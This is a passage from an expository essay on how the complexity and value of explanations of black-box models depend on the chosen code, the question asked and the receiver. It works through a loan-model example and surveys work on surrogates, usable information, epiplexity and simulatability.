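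In practice a teacher would explain only the part the surrogate needs, such as the 34 bits that define one policy. The inequality gives the largest possible difference between two audiences, and the actual difference depends on the explanation.

Conditional complexity depends on the audience, just as the distance to a town depends on where a traveller starts. Replacing the officer with the applicant changes $y$ and can change the result. But once $x$, $y$ and the computer are fixed, $K(x \mid y)$ has only one value, whoever calculates it.

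The definition is a very incomplete model of a person. Nobody can write down everything a loan officer knows. The definition also assumes that the receiver can run any program for as long as it takes. Measures built on a receiver's actual abilities try to remove this limitation. The definition accounts for the officer's purpose only through the choice of which $x$ to describe.

### A structural cost and an alignment cost

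In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to make only one term of the score depend on the audience. They represent a neural network as a diagram of boxes connected by wires. Each box is one part of the computation, and the trained weights determine what it does. An interpretation describes each box in human terms, then combines these descriptions according to the wiring to explain the whole network.

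Like Rao, they look for the shortest explanation whose error stays within a tolerance the user sets. They do not add the explanation's length to its residual, because they can inspect the network without noise.

The difficulty is the length of an explanation in human terms, which they consider subjective because it depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computational abilities. They therefore replace it with the "compositional description length" of a model $M$ under an interpretation $I$:

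$$L(M, I) = L^{\text{rep}}(M) + L^{\text{int}}(M, I).$$

The first term is the representation complexity, which they call an objective structural cost. It counts the bits that describe the wiring diagram $D$ and the function of each kind of box $f$:

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) = L(D) + \sum_f L(f).$$

The second term, interpretation complexity, is subjective. It counts the bits needed to describe how to translate what the boxes do into human terms, and it grows with the gap between the boxes' functions and the concepts the interpreter already has.

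For the loan tree, the structural cost would be the 34 bits for the questions and branches. The alignment cost would be whatever is needed to tell the reader that one of the attributes means "has a guarantor". It would be higher for a reader who does not know what a guarantor is.

Gauderis and colleagues' main theorem is that the compositional description length of an explanation is an upper bound on the length of its shortest description. Anyone who has the wiring, the boxes and the translation can work out the explanation from them, so its shortest description cannot be longer than these three combined. For Kolmogorov complexity, this is true only up to an added constant, because the instructions for combining them also take bits. They leave this constant out.

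Simplifying the wiring lowers the upper bound on the explanation's length, but the explanation itself may not get shorter, because it may already have been much shorter than the bound. Lower structural cost can also come with boxes that are harder to interpret. Under the paper's "parsimony criterion", a simplification is therefore acceptable only if it saves at least as many structural bits as it adds to the alignment cost.

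The paper has a worked example but no experiments. The example is a small linear classifier that labels animals and colours from 64 features. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Structural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate parts, with the colour part also reading the animal features | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
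| Separate parts, with that connection removed | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

Gauderis and colleagues remark that the specific number of bits assigned to each element and parameter matters less than the direction of the inequality. That holds for the last step, which removes both elements and parameters and so saves bits whatever numbers are assigned. The comparison with the undivided box depends on those numbers. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the undivided version would take 2,288 bits and the fully separated one 2,320. Once someone has chosen the code, the structure's description length depends only on the model, but choosing another code can change which version is best.

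They suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure humans are likely to find interpretable, such as sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structure. They then prove that if a shorter structural description never goes with a higher alignment cost, every simplification meets the parsimony criterion. This follows almost immediately from the condition. It is harder to find a code that satisfies the condition for real readers, and the code in the worked example was not designed to do so.

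Different readers may need different codes. Suppose an engineer finds version A of a network easier to interpret than version B, while a doctor finds B easier. No single code can satisfy the condition for both, because it would have to make A shorter for the engineer and B shorter for the doctor. A shared code keeps the structural cost the same for every reader, but the guarantee fails for at least one of these two. Giving each reader a suitable code preserves the guarantee but makes the structural cost depend on the audience.

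Faithfulness also depends on the audience, because the user sets the tolerance and the measure of error is supposed to reflect what matters to the interpreter. The alignment cost remains unmeasured. In the worked example, Gauderis and colleagues say that removing the connection does not raise the alignment cost, which is plausible, but they give no number. Removing the connection saves 80 bits, so by their criterion it would be a mistake if it raised the alignment cost by more than 80 bits.

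The split is still useful because it lets researchers automate the search for simpler structures without asking a person to rate each one. But only the calculation is independent of the audience, since someone still has to choose the code.

### Standard codes, large gaps and families of languages

A defender of objectivity can accept that description lengths depend on the language and propose that everyone use the same language. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick one without "explicit arbitrariness", but an arbitrary standard can still produce agreement, as the metre does when people measure a table. If a regulator adopted the tree code with ten attributes, the loan surrogate would take 33.6 bits to describe, whoever received it.

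The regulator would have to choose the standard code before seeing any models. A lender that could choose the code afterwards could include a short name for its own model and claim that the model takes only a few bits to describe.

Several researchers have looked for a less arbitrary standard. Rathmanner and Hutter consider calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine, but people would first have to agree on the reference machine. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid needing a reference machine. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate, so he imagined universal computers emulating one another at random and asked how often each would turn up in the long run. Using those frequencies as weights in an average would have removed the dependence on any one machine. He proved that no such stable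 set of weights exists for the set of all computers, and argued that the reason suggests every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the set of computers can help in some cases.

*LT^2C^2* proposes a "language of thought", a restricted language in which complexity is computable. If such a language matched the way people think, it would be a less arbitrary standard for explanations. It would also be a model of an audience, people in general, and experiments would have to test whether it fit them.

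Another possible reply is to ignore small differences. Suppose the length of an object's description never differs by more than $c$ bits between two languages. If one object's description is more than $2c$ bits longer than another's in the first language, it is also longer in the second, because switching languages shortens the longer description by at most $c$ bits and lengthens the shorter one by at most $c$ bits.

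Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. If $c$ is 300, comparisons are safe when the gap exceeds 600 bits. We could then say that a surrogate of a thousand bits is simpler than one of a million, but not that a tree of 8 bits is simpler than one of 34. Even the entire loan score of 245 bits is too small to compare reliably with anything of similar size.

The word "reasonable" also has to exclude languages that contain a name for the thing someone wants to describe. But experts have such names for many things in their field, and an explanation written for them will use those names. The constant between the languages of an expert and a beginner can be as large as everything the expert has learned, so a gap of 600 bits doesn't guarantee that the two would rank a pair of explanations the same way.

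A more modest option is to report scores in several languages and trust only the comparisons that come out the same in all of them. The five-question tree has the best total of the three in both loan codes, and the final simplification in the animal classifier saves bits no matter how many bits are assigned to each wire and parameter. But whether the five-question tree is shorter than the one-question tree depends on the code, so an analyst who reports either as simpler should name the code.

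If every universal language were allowed, each surrogate could be among the shortest in some and enormously long in others, so no comparison would hold across all of them. The set of languages therefore has to be limited, and the natural choice is the languages that the expected readers use. For the loan surrogate, the report could then list 33.6 bits for an applicant, 24.9 for an applicant who knows which attributes matter, and 4 for a loan officer. Everyone would see the same list, but the score that applied would depend on the reader.

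## How the choice of inputs and questions changes the score

The lender's five-question tree scores 245 bits when it must account for all 1,024 combinations of attributes, with each combination counted once and all wrong verdicts counted equally. Other choices would change the score, and sometimes which surrogate is best, even with the same code and reader.

### A quarter of the loan model

Suppose we only want to explain verdicts on people with a high income and no missed payments, who make up 256 of the 1,024 combinations. The five-question tree approves all 256 because they meet two of the three conditions, but the black box refuses eight of them.

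Within this block, the tree's questions don't improve its accuracy, because a single leaf marked "approve" makes the same eight errors. That leaf takes 2 bits. Correcting it takes 8 bits for the number of errors and $\log_2 \binom{256}{8} \approx 48.5$ bits to identify them, about 57 in all. A full count must also include about 9 bits to name the block by specifying two of the ten attributes and a value for each. The total is about 67 bits, compared with 256 for a plain table of the block's verdicts.

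| Surrogate | Score over all 1,024 combinations | Score over the block of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 1,030.7 bits | 67.2 bits |
| One-question tree | 868.3 bits | 73.5 bits |
| Five-question tree | 245.2 bits | 98.8 bits |

The order reverses. Approving everyone is the worst of the three surrogates over all the combinations and the best over the block.

The best score is still about a quarter of the plain table's length for both the whole model (24%) and the block (26%). Most of each score is a list of exceptions, which are equally common everywhere. Only the part a person reads shrinks, from 34 bits to 2, with another 9 bits needed to specify where it applies.

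### Weighting inputs and errors

Real applicants are not spread evenly over the 1,024 combinations. Suppose the lender scores the trees on 1,024 actual applications, of which 32 go against the two-out-of-three rule. Suppose also that every applicant with a high income meets at least one of the other two conditions, and that no applicant with a low income meets both. The rule then gives the same result as income alone for everyone who applies, so the one-question tree makes the same 32 errors as the five-question tree. Because it is 25 bits shorter, it has the better score, although its score was 623 bits worse over all the combinations.

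The score also depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. Telling someone that she will get a loan when the black box would refuse her may be worse than the opposite error. Over all the combinations, the five-question tree makes 16 errors of each kind. A surrogate that predicts a refusal for everyone explains nothing, but it makes 512 of the milder errors and none of the worse ones. If the worse kind counts more than 31 times as much, that surrogate has the lower weighted total.

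Rao's average error depends on both choices, through a probability distribution $P$ over inputs and a distance $d$ between outputs, while his worst-case error needs only the distance and the set of possible inputs:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{avg}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[d(f(x), g(x))], \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{worst}}(f,g) = \sup_x d(f(x), g(x)).$$

The average error cannot exceed the worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average, but not the other way round. Suppose a surrogate approximates a model that predicts applicants' probability of default, and its predictions are off by 0.01 for 999 applicants and by 0.9 for one. Its average error is about 0.011 and its worst-case error is 0.9. Rao considers the worst case relevant to safety-critical uses.

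With the worst case, no one has to decide how common each input is, but someone still has to decide which inputs are possible, and one strange case can determine the result. An auditor could instead look for the worst group. The five-question tree is wrong on about 3.1% of the combinations in each of the eight blocks, while the one-question tree is wrong on about 96.9% of them in two blocks.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

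Local surrogates also approximate a model only within a region. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of this region coverage, and treat it as something to trade off against complexity and fidelity. They trained a neural network on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, then fitted linear surrogates to regions of different radius around one case. Fidelity generally fell as the radius grew. The surrogate's weights also changed, and one changed sign, so a feature that counted against a class in a small region counted towards it in a large one. When they fitted decision trees with no limit on depth, smaller regions gave simpler trees.

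They recommend the surrogate with more coverage when two have equal complexity and fidelity, because it generalises to more cases. A region can be so small that an accurate and simple surrogate is hardly useful. *s-LIME* (2022) gives an example where the neighbourhood was so narrow that almost all the weight fell on the case itself, and LIME's surrogate predicted a constant. The "approve" leaf also predicts a constant, but for a larger region.

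Shrinking the region an explanation covers helps only if the black box behaves more simply within the smaller region. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), both the theoretical guarantee and the measured result improved as explanations became more local, except on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The suggested reason is that the model had little local structure to capture on that data set.

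### What a local explanation is about

A local surrogate can fail to describe the region its user has in mind. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on the crescent data. LIME sampled from across the whole data set and gave nearer samples more weight. Its lines tended to follow the overall direction of the boundary between the classes, even where the boundary ran differently near the case being explained. LIME's fidelity, measured inside spheres around each case, was significantly lower in small spheres than in large ones.

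Researchers proposed sampling around the nearest point where the black box changes its classification. On a credit data set, this raised average local fidelity from 0.67 to 0.85. They also chose the radius of the sphere used for the test, and a different radius could have given different figures.

The neighbourhood also varies from method to method. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six methods that claim to explain a single prediction. For the same black box and case, the methods used visibly different sets of points. For one prediction about a person's income, LIME and another popular method, KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that this was to be expected, because the neighbourhood controls what a surrogate's explanation means and the question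 each method answers is not clearly stated.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods into one formula. Each method looks for the surrogate

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi),$$

where $x_0$ is the case to explain, $Z$ determines how to vary it, and $\ell$ measures the error. The methods differ only in $Z$ and $\ell$. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features on and off but weight the combinations differently, while a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features' values.

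Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Each surrogate in the chosen class has a worst-case error. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest of these worst-case errors. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since every surrogate has an error at least that large somewhere, and any neighbourhood containing that point will do. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly recommends describing the region where an explanation is valid.

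How an input is written down can also change its explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict income, then rounded people's ages to the middle of a few broad bins before the model received them. He explained the same 120 predictions under six rounding schemes. KernelSHAP's weight for age changed by more than its own random variation in all six, although at most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed. LIME's weight for age did so in only two. LIME's measure of local fit stayed almost constant, so checking it would not have revealed the change. The ranking of features by importance barely changed under either method.

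Patel shows that, for KernelSHAP, rounding inside the model is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model with rounded inputs. So the explanation was about different inputs, even though the model's parameters never changed.

### Equal scores, different explanations

Han and colleagues add that specifying the neighbourhood determines the best explanation. This is true only if a single surrogate has the lowest error, and several may tie.

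Suppose one of the lender's ten attributes is whether the applicant is under 25, and among actual applicants everyone under 25 has a guarantor and nobody else does. Replacing "has a guarantor" with "is under 25" in the five-question tree changes none of its answers for these applicants. The new tree is the same length and makes the same errors, so it has the same two-part score. But a reader would infer from the original tree that the lender wants a guarantor, and from the new one that it favours young people. A refused applicant of 40 who wonders whether finding a guarantor would help would therefore reach different conclusions from the two trees.

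The lender could find out by running the black box on an invented applicant of 40 with a guarantor. The lender's question is a causal query, a question about what the system would do if someone changed one part of it and left the rest alone. The lender cannot answer it from the actual applications because no such person has applied.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general framework on such queries, which can be about a network's internal parts as well as its inputs. An explanation $e$ is a surrogate that gives an answer $S_e(q)$ to each query $q$. If $q(f)$ is the true answer, $\mu$ is the distribution of the queries we care about and $d$ measures a wrong answer, the surrogate's average error is

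$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\,[d(q(f), S_e(q))].$$

The residual risk is the lowest error rate or distance that any admissible surrogate can reach. It is not the same as the residual in a two-part score. If the residual risk is high, no admissible surrogate answers the queries well. The task is identifiable if only one surrogate reaches this lowest value, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore.

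The paper's smallest example is a system that copies a yes/no input $X$ to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals $X$. An explanation lists the parts that matter and sets the others to 0. Listing A alone, B alone, or both reproduces every output. Preferring short explanations rules out listing both, but A and B remain tied unless the code arbitrarily gives one of them a shorter name.

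Adding more queries can determine which explanation is best. If someone forces A to be 1, the output becomes 1 even when $X$ is 0. The explanation that includes only B wrongly predicts no change, and the explanation that includes only A fails in the same way when someone forces B to be 1. The longer explanation, which includes both parts, becomes the best one because only it predicts the output correctly for every query.

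Removing queries can increase the number of surrogates that answer every query perfectly, but never reduce it. A narrower question may therefore have shorter answers but also more rival ones. In the block of 256 combinations, the rules "approve if income is high" and "approve if there are no missed payments" take the same number of bits and make the same eight errors, but they disagree about everyone outside the block who meets only one of these conditions.

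Such ties are common in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

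In further tests, larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks. In a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits.

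### Explaining a network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper repeats the idea with language models, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a network's activations. It trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

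Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the later layers came closer. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the numbers that represent each word at the start, and it survives a pass through random layers, so the experiment does not show that the trained layers lack it. In a third test, a probe for the location of places explained about 45% of the variation from those initial numbers alone. The final layers of the trained model, the small Pythia-160M, were still clearly better than random ones.

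Comparing the score with guessing shows whether the information is in the network, but finding out whether training added to it requires a comparison with a random network. A researcher who compares only with guessing may mistake information that a random network also contains for something the trained network learned.

### Relative to a question or relative to a person

In all these results the score depends on the question, which doesn't mean it depends on who asks. If a loan officer and an applicant each ask how many bits it takes to describe the black box's verdicts on the 256 combinations with a high income and no missed payments, using the tree code, they get the same answer. Anyone can calculate that approving everyone scores about 67 bits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly describes explanation as an "objective inference problem" once the queries, the admissible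 surrogates and the measure of error are fixed.

The meaning of a request to "explain my case" depends on who makes it, but anyone can calculate the score once we replace "my case" with an application number and choose a neighbourhood of inputs around it.

One objection is that only an audience's purpose gives us a reason to choose one question over another, a view some philosophers of explanation also hold. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a customer who has been refused credit. She may want to know how she differs from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator may want to check the same model for discrimination. These purposes require different neighbourhoods of inputs. Even a global explanation depends on a purpose, since Fossemò and colleagues define it over a "task-relevant region", and somebody has to decide what the task is.

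*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no task is correct independently of the research purpose, and that researchers could choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer. It recommends only that they report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

The objection does refute the idea that a black box has a single score independent of any question. The figure of 245 bits is the score for a question about all the combinations, weighted equally, which neither the customer nor the regulator asked. Requiring a surrogate to be right about every input avoids choosing weights, but only an exact copy of the model's behaviour meets that requirement. Averaging over all possible questions would still require weights for the questions.

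It gives weaker support for the claim that the calculation itself must include a person. Purpose affects the score by determining the question, so one person with two purposes gets two scores. If a regulator writes its question into a rule, the score stays the same when its staff change. A reader's knowledge and abilities affect the score only if someone has used them to choose the code or the admissible surrogates.

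The paper recommends choosing admissible surrogates with readers in mind, because studies suggest that people can mentally simulate only models with a few interacting parts. But it excludes usability studies from its framework, since they measure what people understand and not how faithful an explanation is to the system.

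## Measures that include what the receiver knows and can compute

The five-question loan tree scores 245 bits both for a trainee who has never heard of the lender's policy and for the manager who wrote it, although the manager learns nothing from the tree. Researchers who want a score to reflect this difference include what the reader already knows in some measures and what the reader can work out in others.

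### Information given the user's background

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, treat an explanation as something that makes a prediction less surprising to a particular user. They point out that a linear model with a few features may be interpretable to someone who studied machine learning at university but a black box to someone with no training in linear algebra.

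Their formula uses three quantities for each case. The model's prediction is $\hat{y}$, the explanation is $e$, and $u$ is a "summary" that the user can form on her own from the case's features, such as the prediction of a simple rule she has in mind. The value of the explanation is the conditional mutual information

$$I(e;\hat{y}\mid u) = H(\hat{y}\mid u) - H(\hat{y}\mid u,e).$$

The first term is the user's uncertainty about the prediction before she receives the explanation, and the second is her uncertainty afterwards. This formula averages over many cases, unlike conditional complexity, which concerns a single object.

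We can apply the formula to the loan model by treating all 1,024 combinations as equally likely and using the five-question tree's output for each applicant as the explanation.

| What the reader already has | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Value of the tree's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 bits | 0.201 bits | 0.799 bits |
| The one-question rule's verdict | 0.835 bits | 0.201 bits | 0.634 bits |
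| The five-question tree's verdict | 0.201 bits | 0.201 bits | 0 bits |

The measure is designed to depend on the audience, and the tree therefore provides about 0.80 bits per applicant to a reader who knows nothing, 0.63 to one who knows the one-question rule, and none to one who knows the tree. The remaining 0.2 bits come from the 32 exceptions.

Knowing more can also make an explanation more valuable. For example, an explanation that states only whether the applicant has missed payments is worth 0.16 bits to a reader who knows nothing and 0.23 bits to one who knows the applicant's income, because missed payments matter more in combination with income.

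Jung and Nardelli define the best explanation for a user as the one with the highest value among a set of allowed explanations. They work this out for a linear model whose features follow a normal distribution. The explanation is a list of at most $s$ features, and the best list is the one that predicts $\hat{y}$ most accurately when combined with $u$:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat{y} - \alpha u - \sum_i \beta_i x_i\big)^2\Big], \quad \text{with at most } s \text{ non-zero } \beta_i.$$

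A feature that only repeats what the user's summary contains does not help that user, so users with different summaries can get different lists of features. The algorithm needs each user to supply her summary for a sample of cases. In the paper's experiment, which predicted the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki, no user supplied one. The experiment instead used the average brightness of the surrounding pixels, on the assumption that someone with experience of image processing might use it.

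This measure depends heavily on which explanations are allowed. If the prediction itself were allowed, it would always be the best explanation, because it removes all uncertainty. In the loan example, the black box's verdict alone would give a reader who knows nothing 1 bit of information, more than the tree does.

The formula also assumes knowledge that readers may not have. Suppose a customer reverses the one-question rule and believes that the lender refuses people with high incomes and approves everyone else. Her summary is always the opposite of the rule's verdict, so it contains the same information. The tree is again worth 0.63 bits, although her predictions are wrong for 73% of the combinations. The calculation assumes that she knows how the verdicts relate to her summary, but she is wrong about that relationship.

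### Training a model to suit one user

Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, do without a separate explanation. They measure how predictable the model itself is to a user, and train it to be more predictable. If $h$ is the model and $u$ is a signal from the user about each case, its explainability to her is

$$E(h\mid u) = C - H(h\mid u),$$

where $C$ is a constant that only sets the zero point. If $C$ is 1 bit, the lender's black box has an explainability of 0 for a reader who knows nothing, 0.16 for one who knows the one-question rule and 0.80 for one who knows the five-question tree.

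Training then minimises

$$\hat{L}(h) + \lambda \hat{H}(h\mid u),$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the model's average error on the training data. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the user's expectations and usually makes the model less accurate. In the extreme case, a model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly explainable to every user, whatever her signal.

Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting the signal through surveys, brain measurements or facial expressions, but in their experiments they calculate it. In one experiment, a model learned to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The signal recorded whether a tweet contained any of the five words most common in inappropriate tweets. The resulting decision tree first checked for those words, then used a separate tree for each answer. It correctly classified 92.9% of the tweets in a test set, but Zhang and colleagues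 give no figure for an ordinary tree for comparison.

That experiment set a limit of 2 bits on the user's remaining uncertainty. The prediction was a yes or a no, so the uncertainty could never exceed 1 bit, with or without the limit. In practice, the limit restricted the depth of the trees.

In another experiment, a model predicted a day's maximum temperature in Nuuksio, Finland, from its minimum. The user's signal was the true maximum with some noise added. The experiment shows how accuracy trades off against explainability for an imaginary user who is almost always right, but not how real users would respond.

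### Information a receiver can use

Conditional mutual information has a more basic problem when the reader can see the whole application. The ten attributes determine the black box's verdict, so in theory she has no uncertainty for an explanation to remove, and every explanation calculated from the same attributes is worth 0 bits. The value is 0 because it is calculated as if she could work out everything that follows from what she has.

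Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the assumption that the receiver has unlimited computing power. In their example, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the original text by Shannon's measure, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but someone who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing.

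They represent the receiver by a class $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that she can use to turn what she sees into predictions. Her uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average number of bits that any function in the class achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with seeing nothing:

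$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

The class must let the receiver ignore $X$, which ensures that the result is never negative. If the class contains every possible function, the result is Shannon information.

Suppose receivers differ in how many attributes of an application they can combine. The table shows how much each can learn about the verdicts of two black boxes, the lender's model and the earlier model, which approves applicants with an even number of yes answers.

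| Attributes the receiver can combine | Lender's model | Even-number model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16 bits | 0 bits |
| Three | 0.80 bits | 0 bits |
| All ten | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Even nine attributes reveal nothing about the even-number model, because the verdict depends equally on the one that is missing.

Adding the five-question tree's verdict to the application as an eleventh entry raises the usable information from 0.16 bits to 0.80 for the receiver who can use only one entry, but adds none for the receiver who can combine all ten attributes. Shannon's theory rules out the first receiver's gain, because processing data cannot add information about anything else. Xu and colleagues accept that computation can create usable information, so their measure can account for how a surrogate helps someone who already has all the facts.

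A larger class of functions never leaves more uncertainty than a smaller class it contains. But small classes have a practical advantage, because analysts can reliably estimate usable information from a limited sample if the functions are simple enough.

Researchers can also include the receiver's knowledge. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of usable information, counting only what is usable beyond a variable $W$. If $W$ is the receiver's background knowledge and $\mathcal{V}$ is her abilities, the measure represents the two separately.

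In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied usable information to both people and AI. They studied over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to test whether sellers' texts had become more useful to AI agents since the release of ChatGPT. The language model GPT-5-mini made a decision about each listing. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. The text's usable information is how much it improves the predictions on average, measured in bits.

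Listings created after ChatGPT's release had 0.143 bits more machine-usable information, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in the information that humans could use. The two measures differ in more than the receiver, because one concerns decisions by an AI agent and the other decisions by people. Still, an analyst who looked only at the machine figure would have concluded that the listings had become much more informative, and would have missed that this was hardly true for human readers.

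### Structure that an observer with limited time can find

Usable information leaves out the length of the function that the receiver uses. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put a limit on computing time into a two-part code. Their observer can use any program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best program is the one that minimises

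$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big].$$

The length of this program is the data's "epiplexity", which represents the structure the observer can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to her. The two terms correspond to a surrogate and its residual, except that the surrogate must now run within the time limit. This rules out the brute-force chess program, for example, under any realistic limit.

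The time limit can change both parts drastically. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a few random bits, say 256, into many bits that look random, say a million. An observer with unlimited time can describe the million bits with the program and the original 256. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, an observer with a realistic time limit finds almost a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

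A time limit can also increase the amount of structure. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few simple rules. An observer with enough time only needs to know the rules and run them. An observer who cannot run them may do better by learning what kinds of moving patterns appear and how they behave, which takes a longer description. More time never increases the total of the two parts, but it can make the best explanation longer or shorter. A person may therefore need a longer explanation of the same black box than a computer does.

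Prior knowledge also affects the result. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a risk model that learns about market crises from a simulator's output. If the model sees only the output, it has to learn the structure from that. If it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output can collapse, since little structure is left to learn.

Nobody can search through all programs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data. Their simplest estimate is the area between the network's error curve during training and its final error. They intended the measure for choosing training data, but they also define a version for predicting one variable from another, which could apply to a black box's inputs and outputs. Even then, it would measure how much structure a network of a certain size can find, and a person might find a different amount.

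### What fixing a class of receivers settles

A defender of objectivity could say that these measures are as objective as a two-part score once somebody fixes $\mathcal{V}$ or $T$. This is right in one sense, as it is for a standard code. If a regulator defined the standard receiver as someone who can combine three attributes, every analyst would find 0.80 bits of usable information in a loan application. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure makes such assumptions explicit.

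But the value still depends on the audience, because the class describes the audience. Fixing the class means choosing one receiver, and the score may be of little use to people who differ from that receiver.

Which of two facts is more informative can depend on the reader. Suppose one reader knows only an applicant's income and another knows only whether he has missed payments. Learning about missed payments is worth 0.23 bits to the first reader and nothing to the second, while learning his income is worth nothing to the first and 0.23 bits to the second. A measure that ignores what the reader already knows gives both facts 0.16 bits, which is wrong for both readers.

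A measure of what readers gain from an explanation has to include some limit on the reader, because the gain exists only when readers have limits. Including every possible function in the class removes the receiver, but it turns the measure back into Shannon information, under which no explanation adds anything for a reader who has all the inputs.

The limits are hard to specify for people. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest surveying people or using a model of human behaviour as a stand-in. With a model, the score depends on how good a stand-in it is.

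Usable information also assumes that the receiver picks the best function in her class for the cases at hand, so it measures what she could do after enough practice. An officer who could learn the five-question tree but hasn't seen it gets the same score as a colleague who uses it every day, unless the analyst records the difference as background knowledge. We have to give a particular receiver the explanation and test her to find out what she can do now.

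### Testing whether the receiver can predict the model

Simulatability is how well a receiver given an explanation can predict the model's outputs. It depends on both the explanation's fidelity and the receiver's ability to apply it. A program that follows the five-question loan tree without mistakes predicts 96.9% of the verdicts, while a person who reaches the wrong leaf for a random tenth of applicants predicts 87.5%.

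A surrogate with higher fidelity can have lower simulatability. A program that follows the exact, 191-question tree scores 100%. If our reader made a mistake on one applicant in five because the tree is so much larger, she would score 80% with it. The smaller tree would then be better for her, although the larger one is better for the program. These error rates are invented, but a test would measure the real ones directly, and nobody would have to specify everything the reader knows and can compute.

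The improvement also depends on what the reader could predict beforehand. With the five-question tree and no slips, someone who had been guessing improves by 46.9 percentage points, while someone who already used the one-question rule improves by 23.4. Neither the final accuracy nor the improvement alone shows both this difference and how well each person ends up doing.

The receiver can also be a language model, which is cheaper to test than people. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) describe simulatability tests in which either people or a language model predict the label from the input and the explanation. Their own method measures usable information in text explanations. They applied it to the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. They used one of three language models to convert each explanation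 to a list of numbers, then trained a predictor to recover the label from those numbers.

Zhu and Rudzicz kept each explanation the same while changing the language model that read it, and found patterns in the scores that were specific to particular models. They note that the estimate comes closer to the Shannon information when the predictor performs better. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation contains little information or that the reader is poor at extracting it.

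Some results depend less on the reader. Frey and Ethayarajh found an increase in machine-usable information on Etsy, and the increase also appeared when they used other families of language models. A comparison between two sets of texts can be stable even if the number of bits in each set depends on the model that reads them.

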